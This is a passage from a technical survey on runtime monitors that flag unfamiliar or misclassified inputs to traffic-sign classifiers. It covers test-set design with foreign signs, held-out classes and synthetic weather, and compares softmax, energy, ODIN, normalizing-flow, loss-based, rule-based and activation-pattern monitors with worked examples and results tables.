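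### Belgian signs that a German classifier can read

Germany and Belgium both follow the Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals, so many of their signs look nearly the same and mean the same. *Did You Miss the Sign?* (2019) trained a sign detector on Belgian images alone and then evaluated it on German ones as well, sorting both countries' signs into the same three groups (mandatory, prohibitory and danger). Such a test would make little sense if all Belgian signs were novel to a German system.

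The table matches a sample of Belgian signs with GTSRB's 43 classes by meaning.

| Family | Belgian signs with a GTSRB class | Belgian signs without one |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Children, road works, slippery road, traffic lights, bends | Level crossing, road narrowing on both sides |
| Priority | Stop, give way, priority road | End of priority road, give way to oncoming traffic |
| Prohibition | No entry, no overtaking, speed limit 50 | No cycling, height limit, no left turn, speed limit 90 |
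| Mandatory | Roundabout, ahead only | Cycle path, path shared by cyclists and pedestrians |
| Parking and information | None | No parking, parking, one-way street, residential area |

Roughly 25 of the 62 Belgian classes, or 40%, have a counterpart in GTSRB under this matching. This is an estimate based on the signs' meanings, not a published count, and borderline cases could change it by several classes. For example, a Belgian speed hump warning may or may not count as the same sign as GTSRB's "bumpy road". The share of images with a counterpart may also differ from the share of classes, because some signs are far more common than others.

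GTSRB has classes for the 80 and 100 speed limits but none for 90, so a Belgian 90 sign is a novel class even though it differs from a known sign by one digit. A Belgian 50 sign is not novel because GTSRB already has a class for it. If a dataset puts all speed limits in one class, someone has to sort them by hand into known and novel signs.

The overlap can distort a score badly. Suppose 400 of 1,000 Belgian images have a GTSRB class, and the classifier labels 360 of those correctly and the other 640 images wrongly. A perfect error monitor withholds the 640 wrong labels and accepts the 360 correct ones. If the test counts every Belgian image as novel, this monitor appears to miss 360 of them and gets a detection rate of 64%, while a crude monitor that rejects everything from a Belgian camera gets 100%.

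The 2021 benchmark by Ferreira and colleagues counts every Belgian sign as novel, even though some belong to classes in the training data. Their description of the method mentions no step for removing these shared classes. Kirchheim and Ortmeier avoided the overlap, as did Shao and colleagues, but only by using images without signs as the unfamiliar examples.

It's better to keep the shared classes as a control group than to remove them, even though removing them would fix the scoring. The Belgian stop signs and no-parking signs come from the same cameras, but only the no-parking signs are novel. If a monitor withholds both at the same rate, it is reacting to the Belgian images and not to the unknown signs. If it accepts most of the stop signs and withholds most of the no-parking signs, that is good evidence that it works as intended.

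### Leaving classes out of training

A team can also create novel classes without a second dataset by removing, say, ten of GTSRB's 43 classes, training the classifier on the other 33 and using the ten as unknown signs. The familiar and unfamiliar images then share the same cameras, country and margins, so the monitor cannot rely on differences in these to tell them apart. "Outside the Box" tests its monitor with held-out classes.

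The result depends heavily on which classes the team leaves out. If it removes the 80 km/h limit but keeps the other limits, the unknown sign differs from known ones only in its digits, whereas a removed stop sign would be the only octagon in the dataset. An average over several random choices is more informative than a single choice, and the hardest choice is worth reporting separately.

Holding out classes also leaves the classifier under test with 33 classes, while the one in the car has 43 or more. Adding classes changes the features the network learns, so a monitor's score on the reduced classifier is only a guide to how it would perform on the real one. The held-out signs are ordinary German road signs, so the test does not cover billboards, stickers or foreign designs.

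### Artificial snow, fog and blur

Covariate shift is the easiest kind of unfamiliar input to create, because software can add snow or fog to an existing picture whose correct label is known. The benchmark by Ferreira and colleagues uses 19 such transformations, with strengths from 1 (a little snow) to 5 (heavy snow), for most of its 79 test sets. Grading the strength lets a team plot the classifier's accuracy next to the monitor's rejections. A useful monitor should withhold more labels as the classifier gets worse, not whenever there is a little snow.

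Even mild changes to sign images can reduce a classifier's accuracy. When Shao and colleagues rotated German signs by up to 10 degrees and shifted them by up to a tenth of the image, their classifier's accuracy fell from 97.34% to 84.01%. It still labelled most of the altered signs correctly, so a monitor should not withhold all of those labels.

The main doubt about artificial weather is how well it represents real weather. A snow filter spreads white specks over the whole picture, while real snow sticks to the sign, hides part of it and changes the light around it. A monitor could respond to the filter's texture and fail in real snow, or the reverse. Strong blur may also make a sign 15 pixels wide unreadable to a person, so that the original label no longer fits the picture.

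The choice of images to alter can also cause leakage. Ferreira and colleagues altered the images used to train the classifier and the monitors, although they kept the unaltered test images separate from training. A classifier may well recognize a snowy version of a training image more easily than a snowy image of a new sign, so the altered images are probably easier for it than images taken in real bad weather. Shao and colleagues trained their monitor on the rotated and shifted signs, then used signs from the same altered set in three of their four tests. They do not report whether they kept the training and test images separate.

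Adversarial changes are the remaining way to make unfamiliar inputs. Standard methods include the fast gradient sign method, which Ferreira and colleagues used, and DeepFool, which Shao and colleagues used. These methods test resistance to an attacker, so their results belong in a separate column from the results for snow and foreign signs.

### What newer datasets add

GTSRB leaves out most German signs, and *Synset Signset Germany* fills much of this gap with computer-generated images. It has 105,500 images in 211 classes, with 500 per class, and 43 classes match GTSRB's. The other 168 could serve as novel classes from the same country. Models trained on other datasets came within 1.2 percentage points of GTSRB-trained ones when tested on real GTSRB images, which suggests that synthetic signs are realistic enough to train a classifier. The images may still carry traces of the rendering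 software that a monitor can detect. The 43 shared classes can be used to check for this, since the monitor should accept most of their synthetic images too.

*Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026) introduces TS-1M, a collection of roughly a million images from several regions, and handles labels more carefully than the older work. To test how well a classifier transfers to another dataset, the paper first translates that dataset's labels into one common list. It also excludes all of that dataset's images from the final stage of training, even those in the original training split. The procedure is for testing classifiers, but a monitor test with foreign signs needs the same label translation.

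*The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (2019) contains signs from around the world and withholds the labels of its 10,544 test images, which makes it harder to tune a system to the test. In the conference version, Ertler and colleagues mark which public datasets show each physical sign only once. Those datasets have no risk of leakage between frames.

The Chinese dataset CCTSDB2021 is a candidate for testing in real weather. According to *Squeeze-Aware-YOLO*, it has 18,356 road scenes balanced across several weather conditions and five sizes of sign. However, it sorts signs only into mandatory, prohibitory and warning, so someone would have to relabel them to test whether a classifier confuses a speed limit of 50 with one of 80. The DFG dataset has 200 detailed categories, but its photographers worked by day and avoided bad weather.

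### Boards outside the vocabulary on Indian roads

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026) tested their sign-recognition system, Edge-TSR, on 50,732 video frames from Indian roads, which they labelled by hand. The system runs on a small computer in the car and combines a detector with a 41-class classifier. They trained it on the Indian Nighttime Traffic Sign Dataset (INTSD), which has 14,044 labelled signs.

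Much of the footage consists of the recordings that INTSD's still images were taken from. The stills leave out frames with severe glare or motion blur. With those frames restored, YOLO-TS, an existing sign reader, classified 72.90% of signs correctly on video of dense city traffic, compared with 89.70% on the stills. GTSRB and BTSC also consist of selected still images, so monitor scores on them may also overstate performance.

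On a separate 4,413-frame video of unfamiliar signs, Edge-TSR's accuracy was 37.05%, compared with 75.33% in dense traffic. The gap is hard to interpret. The lower figure covers both known signs with unusual shapes or lettering and signs outside the 41 classes, and it also counts signs that the detector missed. The dense-traffic video comes from the same recordings as the training images, so it probably shows many of the same physical signs, while the unfamiliar video comes from elsewhere. Some of the gap may therefore be due to leakage between the training images and the dense-traffic test.

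Individual frames are more informative, though they are qualitative evidence and give no error rate. In one, the system correctly labelled a large direction board outside its vocabulary "unknown" with 91% confidence. In another, it labelled a decorative blue board with white text "direction" at 89%. Mishra and colleagues regard such confident misreadings as the main failure on unfamiliar signs, and they acknowledge that the classifier cannot reliably abstain. The footage is valuable for testing a monitor because it contains objects that a real detector took for signs, but a team would first have to separate the known signs from the novel ones.

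### A checklist for a sound test set

- Match the class lists of all datasets by meaning before calling anything novel, and check speed limits number by number.
- Keep the foreign signs that do have a class, and report how often the monitor withholds them.
- Put all pictures of one physical sign on the same side of every split, including the split for choosing the alarm threshold.
- Add artificial weather only to pictures that trained neither the classifier nor the monitor, and include some real bad weather.
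- Use the same margin, image size and compression for familiar and unfamiliar images.
- Include things that a detector would mistake for a sign, such as advertisements and stickers on lorries.
- Record for each image what a person could read, what the classifier answered and why the image counts as unfamiliar, so that the monitor can be scored against both the OOD and the OMS target.
- Report results separately for each kind of unfamiliar input, with the number of physical signs as well as the number of images.
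- Save at least one kind of unfamiliar input for the final test, and don't look at it while building the monitor.

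## Monitors that use confidence scores, the image itself or known facts about signs

Most monitors compute an anomaly score for each image and withhold the classifier's label when the score exceeds a threshold. The score can come from the classifier's output, the pixels alone, a second network trained to predict the classifier's errors, or a check against known facts, such as that stop signs are red and octagonal.

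### Confidence, temperature and energy

The simplest monitor uses the confidence that the classifier computes anyway. If p₁ to p₄₃ are the softmax shares, the maximum softmax probability method gives an image x the anomaly score

S(x) = −max pᵢ

The minus sign gives images with low confidence a higher score. A threshold of −0.9 withholds every label with a confidence below 90%. The check needs almost no extra computation, but it accepts any wrong label with high confidence, such as the billboard read as "speed limit 30" at 94%.

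ODIN, a well-known refinement, has two steps. The first divides the classifier's raw class scores, or logits, by a number T, the temperature, before softmax turns them into shares:

pᵢ(x; T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z₄₃/T))

At T = 1 this is ordinary softmax, and a large T makes the shares nearly equal. The second step changes every pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the largest share:

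x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log max pᵢ(x; T))

The gradient ∇ₓ measures how strongly the confidence reacts to each pixel, and "sign" keeps only the direction. ODIN then runs the classifier again on the changed image x̃ and uses −max pᵢ(x̃; T) as the anomaly score. Gasimov (2026), in *Adversarial Attack Detection using Normalizing Flows*, a bachelor thesis from Karlsruhe, explains that confidence rises more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, so the change moves the two groups apart. (The thesis prints a minus sign before ε, which would lower the confidence instead.)

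The energy score drops the shares and works on the logits directly:

E(x) = −T · log(exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z₄₃/T))

Large logits give a very negative energy, which counts as familiar. The table applies all three ideas to a classifier with three classes (30, 50 and stop) and two invented images. It leaves out ODIN's pixel change.

| | Billboard | Blurred 30 sign |
|---|---|---|
| Logits for 30, 50, stop | 8, 5, 0 | 12, 10, −4 |
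| Shares at T = 1 | 95.23%, 4.74%, 0.03% | 88.08%, 11.92%, 0.00% |
| Shares at T = 1000 | 33.46%, 33.36%, 33.19% | 33.53%, 33.47%, 33.00% |
| Energy at T = 1 | −8.05 | −12.13 |

Ordinary softmax gives the billboard more confidence than the real sign, because at T = 1 the largest share depends almost entirely on the gap between the best class and the runner-up. At T = 1000 all the shares are close to a third, but the real sign now has the higher maximum. With n classes and a large T, the largest share is approximately

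1/n + (largest logit − average logit) / (n · T)

so it depends on how far the best class stands above the average of all classes. The difference between the two images is less than a tenth of a percentage point. A computer can apply a threshold that fine, but nobody can read the result as a confidence any more.

The energy score also ranks these two images correctly and, unlike softmax, depends on the overall level of the logits. Lowering every logit of the billboard by 6 would raise its energy from −8.05 to −2.05. The score fails when an unfamiliar image produces high logits, or when a small, distant sign of a known class produces low ones.

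The energy score takes about as little computation as the softmax score. ODIN needs two runs of the classifier and one backward pass to compute the gradient, a step that ordinary classification does not require.

### What AUROC measures

Researchers usually compare such scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of unfamiliar images the monitor flags against the share of familiar images it flags, at every threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image has a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting as half.

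For example, if three unfamiliar images score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four familiar ones score 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, there are 12 pairs of one unfamiliar and one familiar image. The unfamiliar image scores higher in 10 of them, so the AUROC is 10/12, or 83%. Guessing gives 50%, and a value below 50% means the monitor tends to score familiar images higher than unfamiliar ones.

AUROC is calculated without choosing a threshold, but a car has to use one, so many studies also report the FPR95. This is the share of familiar images that the monitor flags when its threshold is low enough to flag 95% of the unfamiliar ones. In the example, the threshold has to be 0.4 to flag all three unfamiliar images. The familiar image with a score of 0.8 is then flagged too, so the FPR95 is 25%.

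### Rebuilding the image

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. A colour image of 32×32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and the code might have a few dozen. If the network trains only on traffic signs, it learns to use this limited space for rims, arrows and digits, and should rebuild other things badly. If x̂ is the rebuilt image, the anomaly score is the average squared difference between the two:

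S(x) = (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

where n is the number of pixel values. The monitor costs one run of the autoencoder per sign and can run at the same time as the classifier.

The monitor may still reconstruct a novel sign well if the sign is made of familiar parts, and it reconstructs a known sign with an unusual sticker badly even though the classifier can read it. It also cannot detect when the classifier misreads a clean 50 sign as 80, because nothing is wrong with the image. One variant in the survey by Schotschneider and colleagues also checks whether the code lies in the usual range. Its developers tested it on handwritten digits, clothing and photographs of objects, but not on signs.

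### Estimating how common an image is

A density monitor estimates how probable an image is, given the training images, and flags improbable ones. Gasimov used a normalizing flow, a network made of reversible steps that turns an image x into a list of numbers z = g(x). Training adjusts the steps until the lists for familiar images follow a standard normal distribution, for which the density is easy to calculate. The density of the image is then

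log p(x) = log p_Z(g(x)) + log |det(∂g/∂x)|

and the anomaly score is −log p(x). The second term corrects for the amount by which g stretches or squeezes the space around the image.

For example, suppose the brightness of one pixel averages 0.5 in the training images, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The flow is then g(x) = (x − 0.5)/0.1, which stretches distances tenfold and so adds log 10 = 2.30 to the log-likelihood. A brightness of 0.5 becomes z = 0 and has an anomaly score of −1.38, while a brightness of 0.8 becomes z = 3 and has a score of 3.12.

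Real images need a more complex flow because their pixels depend on one another. Each step in Gasimov's flow splits the numbers into two halves, leaves the first half unchanged and uses it to compute a scale and a shift for each number in the second. The step can be reversed because the same scales and shifts can be computed again from the unchanged half, and the stretching factor is the product of the scales.

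Gasimov trained one flow on pixels alone and another on pixels combined with the classifier's internal features. The unfamiliar images came from three adversarial attacks: FGSM, which changes the pixels in one step, and PGD and APGD, which use many steps. APGD reduced the accuracy of six GTSRB classifiers from 96–99% to 2–7%. The table gives each monitor's range of AUROC over the six classifiers. One of the monitors is a variational autoencoder (VAE), which encodes an image as a probability distribution and can flag images by the uncertainty of that distribution.

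| Monitor | FGSM | PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 81.0–95.5% | 50.7–81.6% | 49.8–81.6% |
| ODIN | 76.0–95.5% | 45.6–81.0% | 45.0–81.3% |
| Energy | 4.7–89.5% | 19.3–76.0% | 19.6–84.6% |
| VAE | 60.7–62.1% | 54.3–54.8% | 53.3–57.0% |
| Flow on pixels | 99.99–100% | 99.96–100% | 97.4–99.2% |
| Flow on pixels and features | 98.4–99.9% | 89.3–99.9% | 93.9–98.6% |

ODIN did not beat plain softmax in any of the 18 combinations of classifier and attack. The energy score's 4.7% result comes from a classifier whose logits were nearly always larger for attacked images than for clean ones, so the monitor ranked the two groups almost entirely backwards. For the other five classifiers, the ranking under the same attack was mostly right. An engineer therefore can't assume that an energy score that works on one network will work on another.

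The pixel flow's near-perfect scores come from a favourable test. The attacks could change each pixel by up to a tenth of the brightness range, about three times the 8/255 that the thesis gives as the standard limit, and larger changes are easier to detect. They also spread fine noise over the whole picture, which a model of pixel statistics should be well suited to detect. A Belgian 90 sign has no such noise, so there is little reason to expect the flow to perform as well on it. Gasimov did not test novel signs, real weather or physical stickers, and acknowledges that an attacker who knew about the flow could design changes that defeat both it and the classifier.

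Gasimov concludes that adding the classifier's features makes the monitor worse, because a successful attack gives the image features that are normal for the wrong class. The GTSRB results fit this explanation, but on the Slovenian DFG signs, the flow with features did better than the one without them in 15 of 18 combinations, once by 97.9% to 80.1%.

The difference in running time is clearer. In a timing test on American signs, the pixel flow added 0.3 milliseconds per image, which raised the total for a ResNet18 classifier from 0.62 to 0.92 milliseconds. The total was 10.98 milliseconds when the flow used features instead. Gasimov ran the experiments on powerful graphics processors, so a car's computer would probably take longer.

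### Learning where the classifier goes wrong

The density monitor never uses the classifier's label, so it cannot learn which familiar signs the classifier confuses. Scholz, Hauer and colleagues, in *Improvement of Rejection for AI Safety through Loss-Based Monitoring*, trained a second network to predict this from the image. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the finished classifier on labelled images that it did not train on.
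2. Compute the loss for each image, L = −log p_c, where p_c is the share that the classifier gave to the correct class.
3. Mark the image "reject" if its loss is above a limit t, and "keep" otherwise.
4. Train a second network to predict this mark from the image alone.

In the car, the second network accepts or rejects the classifier's label without needing the true class. It also doesn't use the classifier's confidence, so it can reject a wrong label that the classifier gives with 99% confidence.

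The second network's training depends heavily on the loss limit t. When a label is wrong, the correct class received less than half the probability, so the loss is above −log 0.5, or 0.693. Setting t = 0.6 marks all the errors and few correct labels, but the second network did not learn to separate the two groups at that value. Scholz and colleagues attribute this to having too few examples to reject. For GTSRB they chose t = 0.005, which marks every image whose correct class received less than 99.5%, so a 50 sign read correctly at 99% becomes an example to reject.

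In the test, the classifier and the monitor were small networks of the same design. The monitor was trained on 7,840 images, a fifth of GTSRB's training set, and the results are from the official test set. The monitor is compared with a softmax threshold that rejects labels with a confidence below 80%. The table gives shares of all test images, except in the last two rows.

| | No monitor | Second network | Softmax threshold |
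|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 90.48% | 53.21% | 82.87% |
| Wrong but accepted | 9.52% | 2.11% | 2.29% |
| Withheld | 0% | 44.69% | 14.81% |
| Share of errors caught | 0% | 77.87% | 75.95% |
| Share of accepted labels that are wrong | 9.5% | 3.8% | 2.7% |

The second network cut the error rate from 9.52% to 2.11%, but it withheld about 41% of the correct labels, compared with 8% for the softmax threshold. Its error rate is slightly lower than the softmax threshold's, but it does worse in the last row, which is calculated from the first two, because it accepts far fewer labels and a larger share of them are wrong.

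The second network caught errors at all levels of confidence, whereas the softmax threshold by construction misses every error above 80% confidence. This could justify using the second network alongside a softmax threshold, but hardly instead of one. However, it rejected every sign in three rare classes, so a car with this monitor could never use those signs, and it did little to reduce confusion between speed limits.

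The classifier was weak by GTSRB standards. Scholz and colleagues cite an improved version of the same design with an error rate below 1%. That version would make fewer than 80 errors on 7,840 images, leaving few errors to train the monitor on. In this study, the monitor also needs as much computation as the classifier, and they did not test it on novel signs. It is trained only on signs from the known classes, so it is not trained to reject a billboard.

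### A stop sign is red and octagonal

People know facts about signs that a classifier never has to learn explicitly. If an image labelled "stop" shows something blue and round, then the label is wrong or the sign is very strange. Kirchheim and Ortmeier built this kind of check for GTSRB with three networks, one for the class, one for the shape and one for the colour. Each class has a known shape and colour, so they could derive the extra training labels without looking at the images again. They then wrote one rule for each of the 43 classes, for example:

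class = stop → colour = red and shape = octagon

The arrow means "if … then". Any image that the classifier does not label "stop" satisfies the rule, so an image can break only the rule for its predicted class.

A strict monitor would reject every image that breaks its rule. Kirchheim and Ortmeier put the rules into a Markov logic network instead, a model that gives each rule a weight learned from familiar images. With φᵢ as 1 if the image satisfies rule i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ as the weight, the anomaly score is

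D_M(x) = −Σ wᵢ · φᵢ(x)

Breaking a rule raises the score by the rule's weight, which was about 4.89 for the stop sign. An engineer can therefore trace an alarm to a particular rule, which is impossible with an energy score.

The rules can also supplement another detector. If that detector gives the image a score D(x), let p be the share of familiar images that score at least as high. The combined score is D_M(x) · p. Because D_M is normally negative, a very unusual image, with p near 0, gets a combined score near 0, at the high end of the scale, while a typical image scores far lower.

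The eight sources of unfamiliar images were the photograph collections LSUN and TinyImageNet (each in a cropped and a resized version), Places365 and iNaturalist, and two kinds of random noise. The table gives averages over ten training runs. MLN is the Markov logic network, and "Logic" is the strict version of the rules. An ensemble combines several separately trained classifiers, and the five methods from SHE to ReAct use or modify the classifier's inner activations. A plus sign after a name marks versions that add a network trained on small everyday photographs as examples of unfamiliar images. AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve, with either the familiar or the unfamiliar images as the ones to find.

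| Detector | AUROC | AUPR, familiar | AUPR, unfamiliar | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 98.96% | 99.04% | 96.62% | 3.04% |
| Energy | 99.05% | 98.85% | 98.28% | 3.58% |
| Ensemble | 99.80% | 99.84% | 99.35% | 0.86% |
| SHE | 84.13% | 83.23% | 84.69% | 61.00% |
| Mahalanobis | 99.23% | 99.55% | 94.67% | 1.85% |
| ViM | 99.47% | 99.63% | 97.30% | 1.71% |
| DICE | 99.04% | 98.83% | 98.24% | 3.62% |
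| ReAct | 96.85% | 98.04% | 86.54% | 9.70% |
| Logic | 86.17% | 91.73% | 90.72% | 93.76% |
| Logic + ensemble | 99.85% | 99.90% | 99.35% | 0.48% |
| MLN | 86.16% | 91.72% | 89.66% | 93.76% |
| MLN + ensemble | 99.89% | 99.90% | 99.57% | 0.54% |
| MLN + Mahalanobis | 99.71% | 99.79% | 98.50% | 1.20% |
| Logic + ensemble + | 99.82% | 99.93% | 99.32% | 0.36% |
| MLN + ensemble + | 99.95% | 99.97% | 99.74% | 0.13% |
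| MLN + Mahalanobis + | 99.93% | 99.95% | 99.74% | 0.26% |

On their own, the rules reached an AUROC above 86%, far better than guessing but well below plain softmax. The strict version is a yes-or-no check, so its AUROC is 50% plus half the difference between the rates at which unfamiliar and familiar images break a rule. Its AUROC of 86.17% therefore means that unfamiliar images broke a rule about 72 percentage points more often than familiar ones. If hardly any real signs broke a rule, roughly a quarter of the living rooms, plants and noise patterns passed the check. The FPR95 was as high as 93.76% because flagging 95% of the unfamiliar images means flagging many that break no rule, and nearly all the real signs along with them.

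Adding the rules to the ensemble reduced its FPR95 from 0.86% to 0.54%, or from 86 to 54 flagged signs in 10,000. The rules also raised the AUROC of softmax from 98.96% to 99.60%, and that of SHE, the weakest of the standard methods, from 84.13% to 95.04%. The learned weights made little difference on traffic signs, where the strict rules did just as well with the ensemble. The weights mattered more in a second experiment, on photographs of faces, where the rules have many exceptions.

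Most of the extra computation comes from running three networks instead of one. Checking the 43 rules adds several milliseconds per batch of images on a data-centre processor. Using one network to extract the features, with three small output layers for class, shape and colour, would reduce the computation, but it lowered the AUROC of the rules alone from 86.16% to 53.61%, barely above guessing. Because the outputs share features, they tend to make the same mistakes and seldom contradict one another. Adding the rules from this design to an ensemble made the ensemble slightly worse.

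### A novel sign with a familiar shape and colour

This experiment did not test novel signs, which are harder to detect. A Belgian speed limit sign of 90, for example, is round with a red rim. The classifier will probably label it as one of the German speed limits, and the other two networks will return "round" and "red". These results break no rule, so D_M is the same as for a real German sign. Only the other detector in the combined score can then flag the sign.

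This is likely to be common with foreign signs, because sign designers deliberately reuse a few shapes and colours. Judging by their designs, 13 of GTSRB's 43 classes are round and red, 15 are upright triangles with a red rim, 8 are blue discs, and 4 are round grey and black signs that end a restriction. Only stop, give way and priority road each have a unique combination of shape and colour. The Belgian signs for no cycling, a height limit and a level crossing all fit one of the large groups. The rules also cannot catch a clean 50 sign misread as 80, because both are round and red, though they could catch a 50 misread as "stop".

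A sign with a new shape may not trigger an alarm either. GTSRB has no rectangular signs, so the shape network must return one of the shapes it was trained on. If it returns "round" for a blue rectangular parking sign and the classifier returns "ahead only", which is a blue disc, the rule is again satisfied. Rules can also cause false alarms. When the red of an old stop sign has faded, the colour network may no longer return "red", and the monitor raises the anomaly score even though the label is correct.

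More detailed features would help with some of these cases. FEV's *Traffic Sign Classification* (2025), a leaflet from an engineering company, describes separate sub-classifiers for shape, border, background, text and symbol, and a rejection class. A text classifier that read "90" would contradict the label "80", but it would need training data beyond GTSRB because none of that dataset's speed limits contains a 9.

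### One monitor for each weakness

The methods so far respond to different problems. The pixel flow responds to noise, the second network to familiar confusions, and the rules to contradictions. *Insufficiency-Driven DNN Error Detection in the Context of SOTIF* (Hacker and Seewig, 2023) builds on this idea by combining monitors for traffic-sign recognition and assigning them to a network's functional insufficiencies, the weaknesses described in ISO 21448.

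According to Schotschneider and colleagues, the monitors cover robustness, uncertainty and interpretability. They use adversarial perturbations, the classifier's confidence scores and saliency maps, which show how much each part of the image contributed to the label. For example, a saliency map could show that a "speed limit 30" label depends on the background rather than the digits. A meta-model takes the outputs of all the monitors and predicts which triggering condition is present. Hacker and Seewig tested the system on driving scenes they generated in 3D, on German road scenes from GTSDB and on cropped signs from GTSRB.

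This is the only one of the sixteen methods in the survey's overview that is listed for OOD inputs, adversarial perturbations and in-distribution errors together. It also predicts the cause, which is more useful to the car than an alarm alone because the right response depends on the cause. However, all the monitors add to the running time, and the meta-model has to learn from examples of each condition. If a condition is missing from those examples, the meta-model has to handle inputs unlike its training data, which is the same problem the classifier has.

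## Monitors that compare neuron activations with training

Images of the same class tend to produce similar neuron activations in the inner layers close to a classifier's output. A monitor can therefore record the activations that each class's training images produce, and withhold a label when a new image's activations don't match the record for the predicted class. This requires access to the inner layers.

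### Which neurons are on

Many classifiers apply ReLU, max(0, v), to each neuron's value v, which replaces negative values with zero. A neuron is "on" if the result is positive and "off" if it is zero. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, write the state of a layer as a row of ones and zeros, called its activation pattern. After training, they run every training image through the network and store, for each class, the patterns of the images that the network classified correctly. In the car, the monitor raises an alarm if a new image's pattern is not among those stored for the predicted class.

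Exact matching would cause many false alarms, because even 21 neurons have about 2.1 million possible patterns and the training images produce only a small share of them. The monitor therefore also accepts patterns that are close to a stored one. The Hamming distance H(p, q) is the number of neurons in which the patterns p and q differ. If Z_c is the set of stored patterns for class c, the monitor accepts every pattern in

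Z_c^γ = {p : H(p, q) ≤ γ for at least one q in Z_c}

The engineer chooses γ. Suppose a layer has three neurons, and every correctly classified stop sign in the training set produced the pattern 001, with only the third neuron on:

| γ | Patterns accepted as "stop" | Patterns that raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 001 | The other seven |
| 1 | 001, 101, 011, 000 | 111, 100, 010, 110 |
| 2 | All except 110 | 110 |
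| 3 | All eight | None |

A new image with activations of 1.2, 0 and 0.8 has the pattern 101, which raises an alarm at γ = 0 but not at γ = 1. At γ = 3 this small monitor is useless because it accepts every pattern. With 21 neurons, each stored pattern at γ = 3 covers 1 + 21 + 210 + 1,330 = 1,562 patterns, which is under 0.1% of the total.

The monitor stores the set as a binary decision diagram to make searching fast. This is a flowchart that checks one neuron at a time and merges branches with the same outcome. For the set {001}, it checks that the first neuron is off, then that the second is off, then that the third is on, and the monitor raises an alarm if any check fails. A lookup takes at most one step per neuron, however many patterns the set contains.

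The diagram also makes the set easy to enlarge. Ignoring the first neuron turns 001 into 001 and 101, ignoring the second gives 001 and 011, and ignoring the third gives 001 and 000. Together these are the four patterns for γ = 1, and repeating the step gives those for γ = 2.

However, the diagram can become very large, and Cheng and colleagues put the practical limit at around 200 neurons. For bigger layers, they monitor only the neurons that most affect the score of the class in question, as measured by the derivative of that score with respect to each neuron's activation. In the last hidden layer, this derivative is normally the weight that connects the neuron to the class.

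A later version by other researchers stores all patterns in an array instead of the diagram and compares the new pattern with them in parallel on a graphics processor, according to *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, a tutorial on monitoring methods by Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023).

### The stop-sign experiment

The 2018 paper tests the method on a GTSRB classifier that misclassified 3.27% of the validation images. The monitor covered only the stop sign and used a quarter of the 84 neurons in the last hidden layer. The percentages in the table come from the paper, but the counts in the last column are inferred.

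| γ | Images flagged | Share of flagged images that were misclassified | Inferred counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% | 79 flagged, 8 of them wrong |
| 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% | 36 flagged, 7 of them wrong |
| 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% | 17 flagged, 7 of them wrong |
| 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% | 11 flagged, 6 of them wrong |

The paper doesn't give the number of images, but all eight percentages fit a sample of 240, or a multiple of 240, to within a hundredth of a percentage point. If the sample was 240 images, raising γ from 0 to 3 removed 66 of the 71 false alarms and lost only two of the eight detected errors.

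The result is still very uncertain because the monitor flagged only 11 images. Six of them had wrong labels, so the 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong labels runs from about 28% to 79%. This interval assumes that the images are independent, and the uncertainty would be larger if several showed the same physical sign. Cheng and colleagues also recommend choosing γ on a validation set, and these are validation results. A fair test of a monitor tuned this way requires new images.

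The figures aren't enough to calculate what share of the stop-sign errors the monitor caught. The 3.27% error rate presumably covers all 43 classes. It can't be the rate for this sample, because the misclassified images flagged at γ = 0 alone make up 3.33% of the sample. The paper also doesn't state whether the sample consisted of real stop signs or of images that the network had labelled "stop", which are the only images the stop-sign monitor would receive in a car.

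The share of errors caught can be calculated for a second experiment in the paper, on handwritten digits. That network misclassified 1.19% of its images. At γ = 0 the monitor flagged 7.66% of all images, and 10.70% of those were misclassified, so it caught about 69% of the errors. At γ = 2 the share of flagged images that were misclassified rose to 31.66%, mainly because the monitor flagged far fewer images (0.6%), and it caught only about 16% of the errors.

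Both experiments used ordinary test images, so they show how the monitor handles errors on familiar inputs but not whether it would detect a foreign or snow-covered sign.

### What a new pattern proves

Cheng and colleagues argue that the monitor's reports of unseen patterns are "always genuine". They contrast this "sure guarantee" with the probabilities a learned detector outputs, and expect the guarantee to make the monitor easier to certify for safety-critical use.

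The guarantee holds because the monitor stores every pattern that a correctly classified training image of the class produced. An alarm therefore means that the new pattern differs from each stored pattern in more than γ neurons, but the label may still be correct. In the stop-sign experiment, the label was correct for about 90% of the alarms at γ = 0 and nearly half at γ = 3.

There is some reason to expect a link between new patterns and errors because, as Guérin and colleagues point out, a misclassified image probably doesn't resemble the other members of its class inside the network. But the strength of this link has to be measured, so the engineer still has to rely on probabilities. The paper's interpretation of the 54.54% assumes that images on the road resemble the validation images, but a monitor for unfamiliar inputs matters most when the two differ.

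The guarantee also does not cover the labels that the monitor accepts. A novel sign can switch on the same neurons as a known one, and the monitor would then pass on a wrong label without an alarm. The 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes the alarm better, with the more modest claim that an unseen pattern gives grounds to "reasonably doubt" whether the training data was sufficient or the input familiar.

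### Boxes around the activation values

An on/off pattern does not distinguish an activation of 0.01 from one of 50. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) use the activation values instead. For each class, their monitor records the lowest and highest activation of every neuron over the correctly classified training images. These limits form a box with one dimension per neuron, and the monitor accepts a label only if the new image's activations lie inside a box for the predicted class.

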